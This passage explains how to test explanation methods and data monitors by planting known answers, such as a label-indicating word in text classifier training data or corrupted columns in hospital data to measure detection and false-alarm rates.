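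Planting a known answer gives firmer evidence. For text classifiers, researchers can add a word that indicates the label to the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the explanation ranks that word near the top. The planted feature has to match the question. A shortcut like this word tests whether the scores identify what a model uses, while a corrupted column, like the swapped operating rooms in the hospital study, tests whether they identify what has gone wrong. To measure how often the monitor catches a fault and how often it raises a false alarm, a hospital could plant many faults of different sizes and also run the monitor on data without any.
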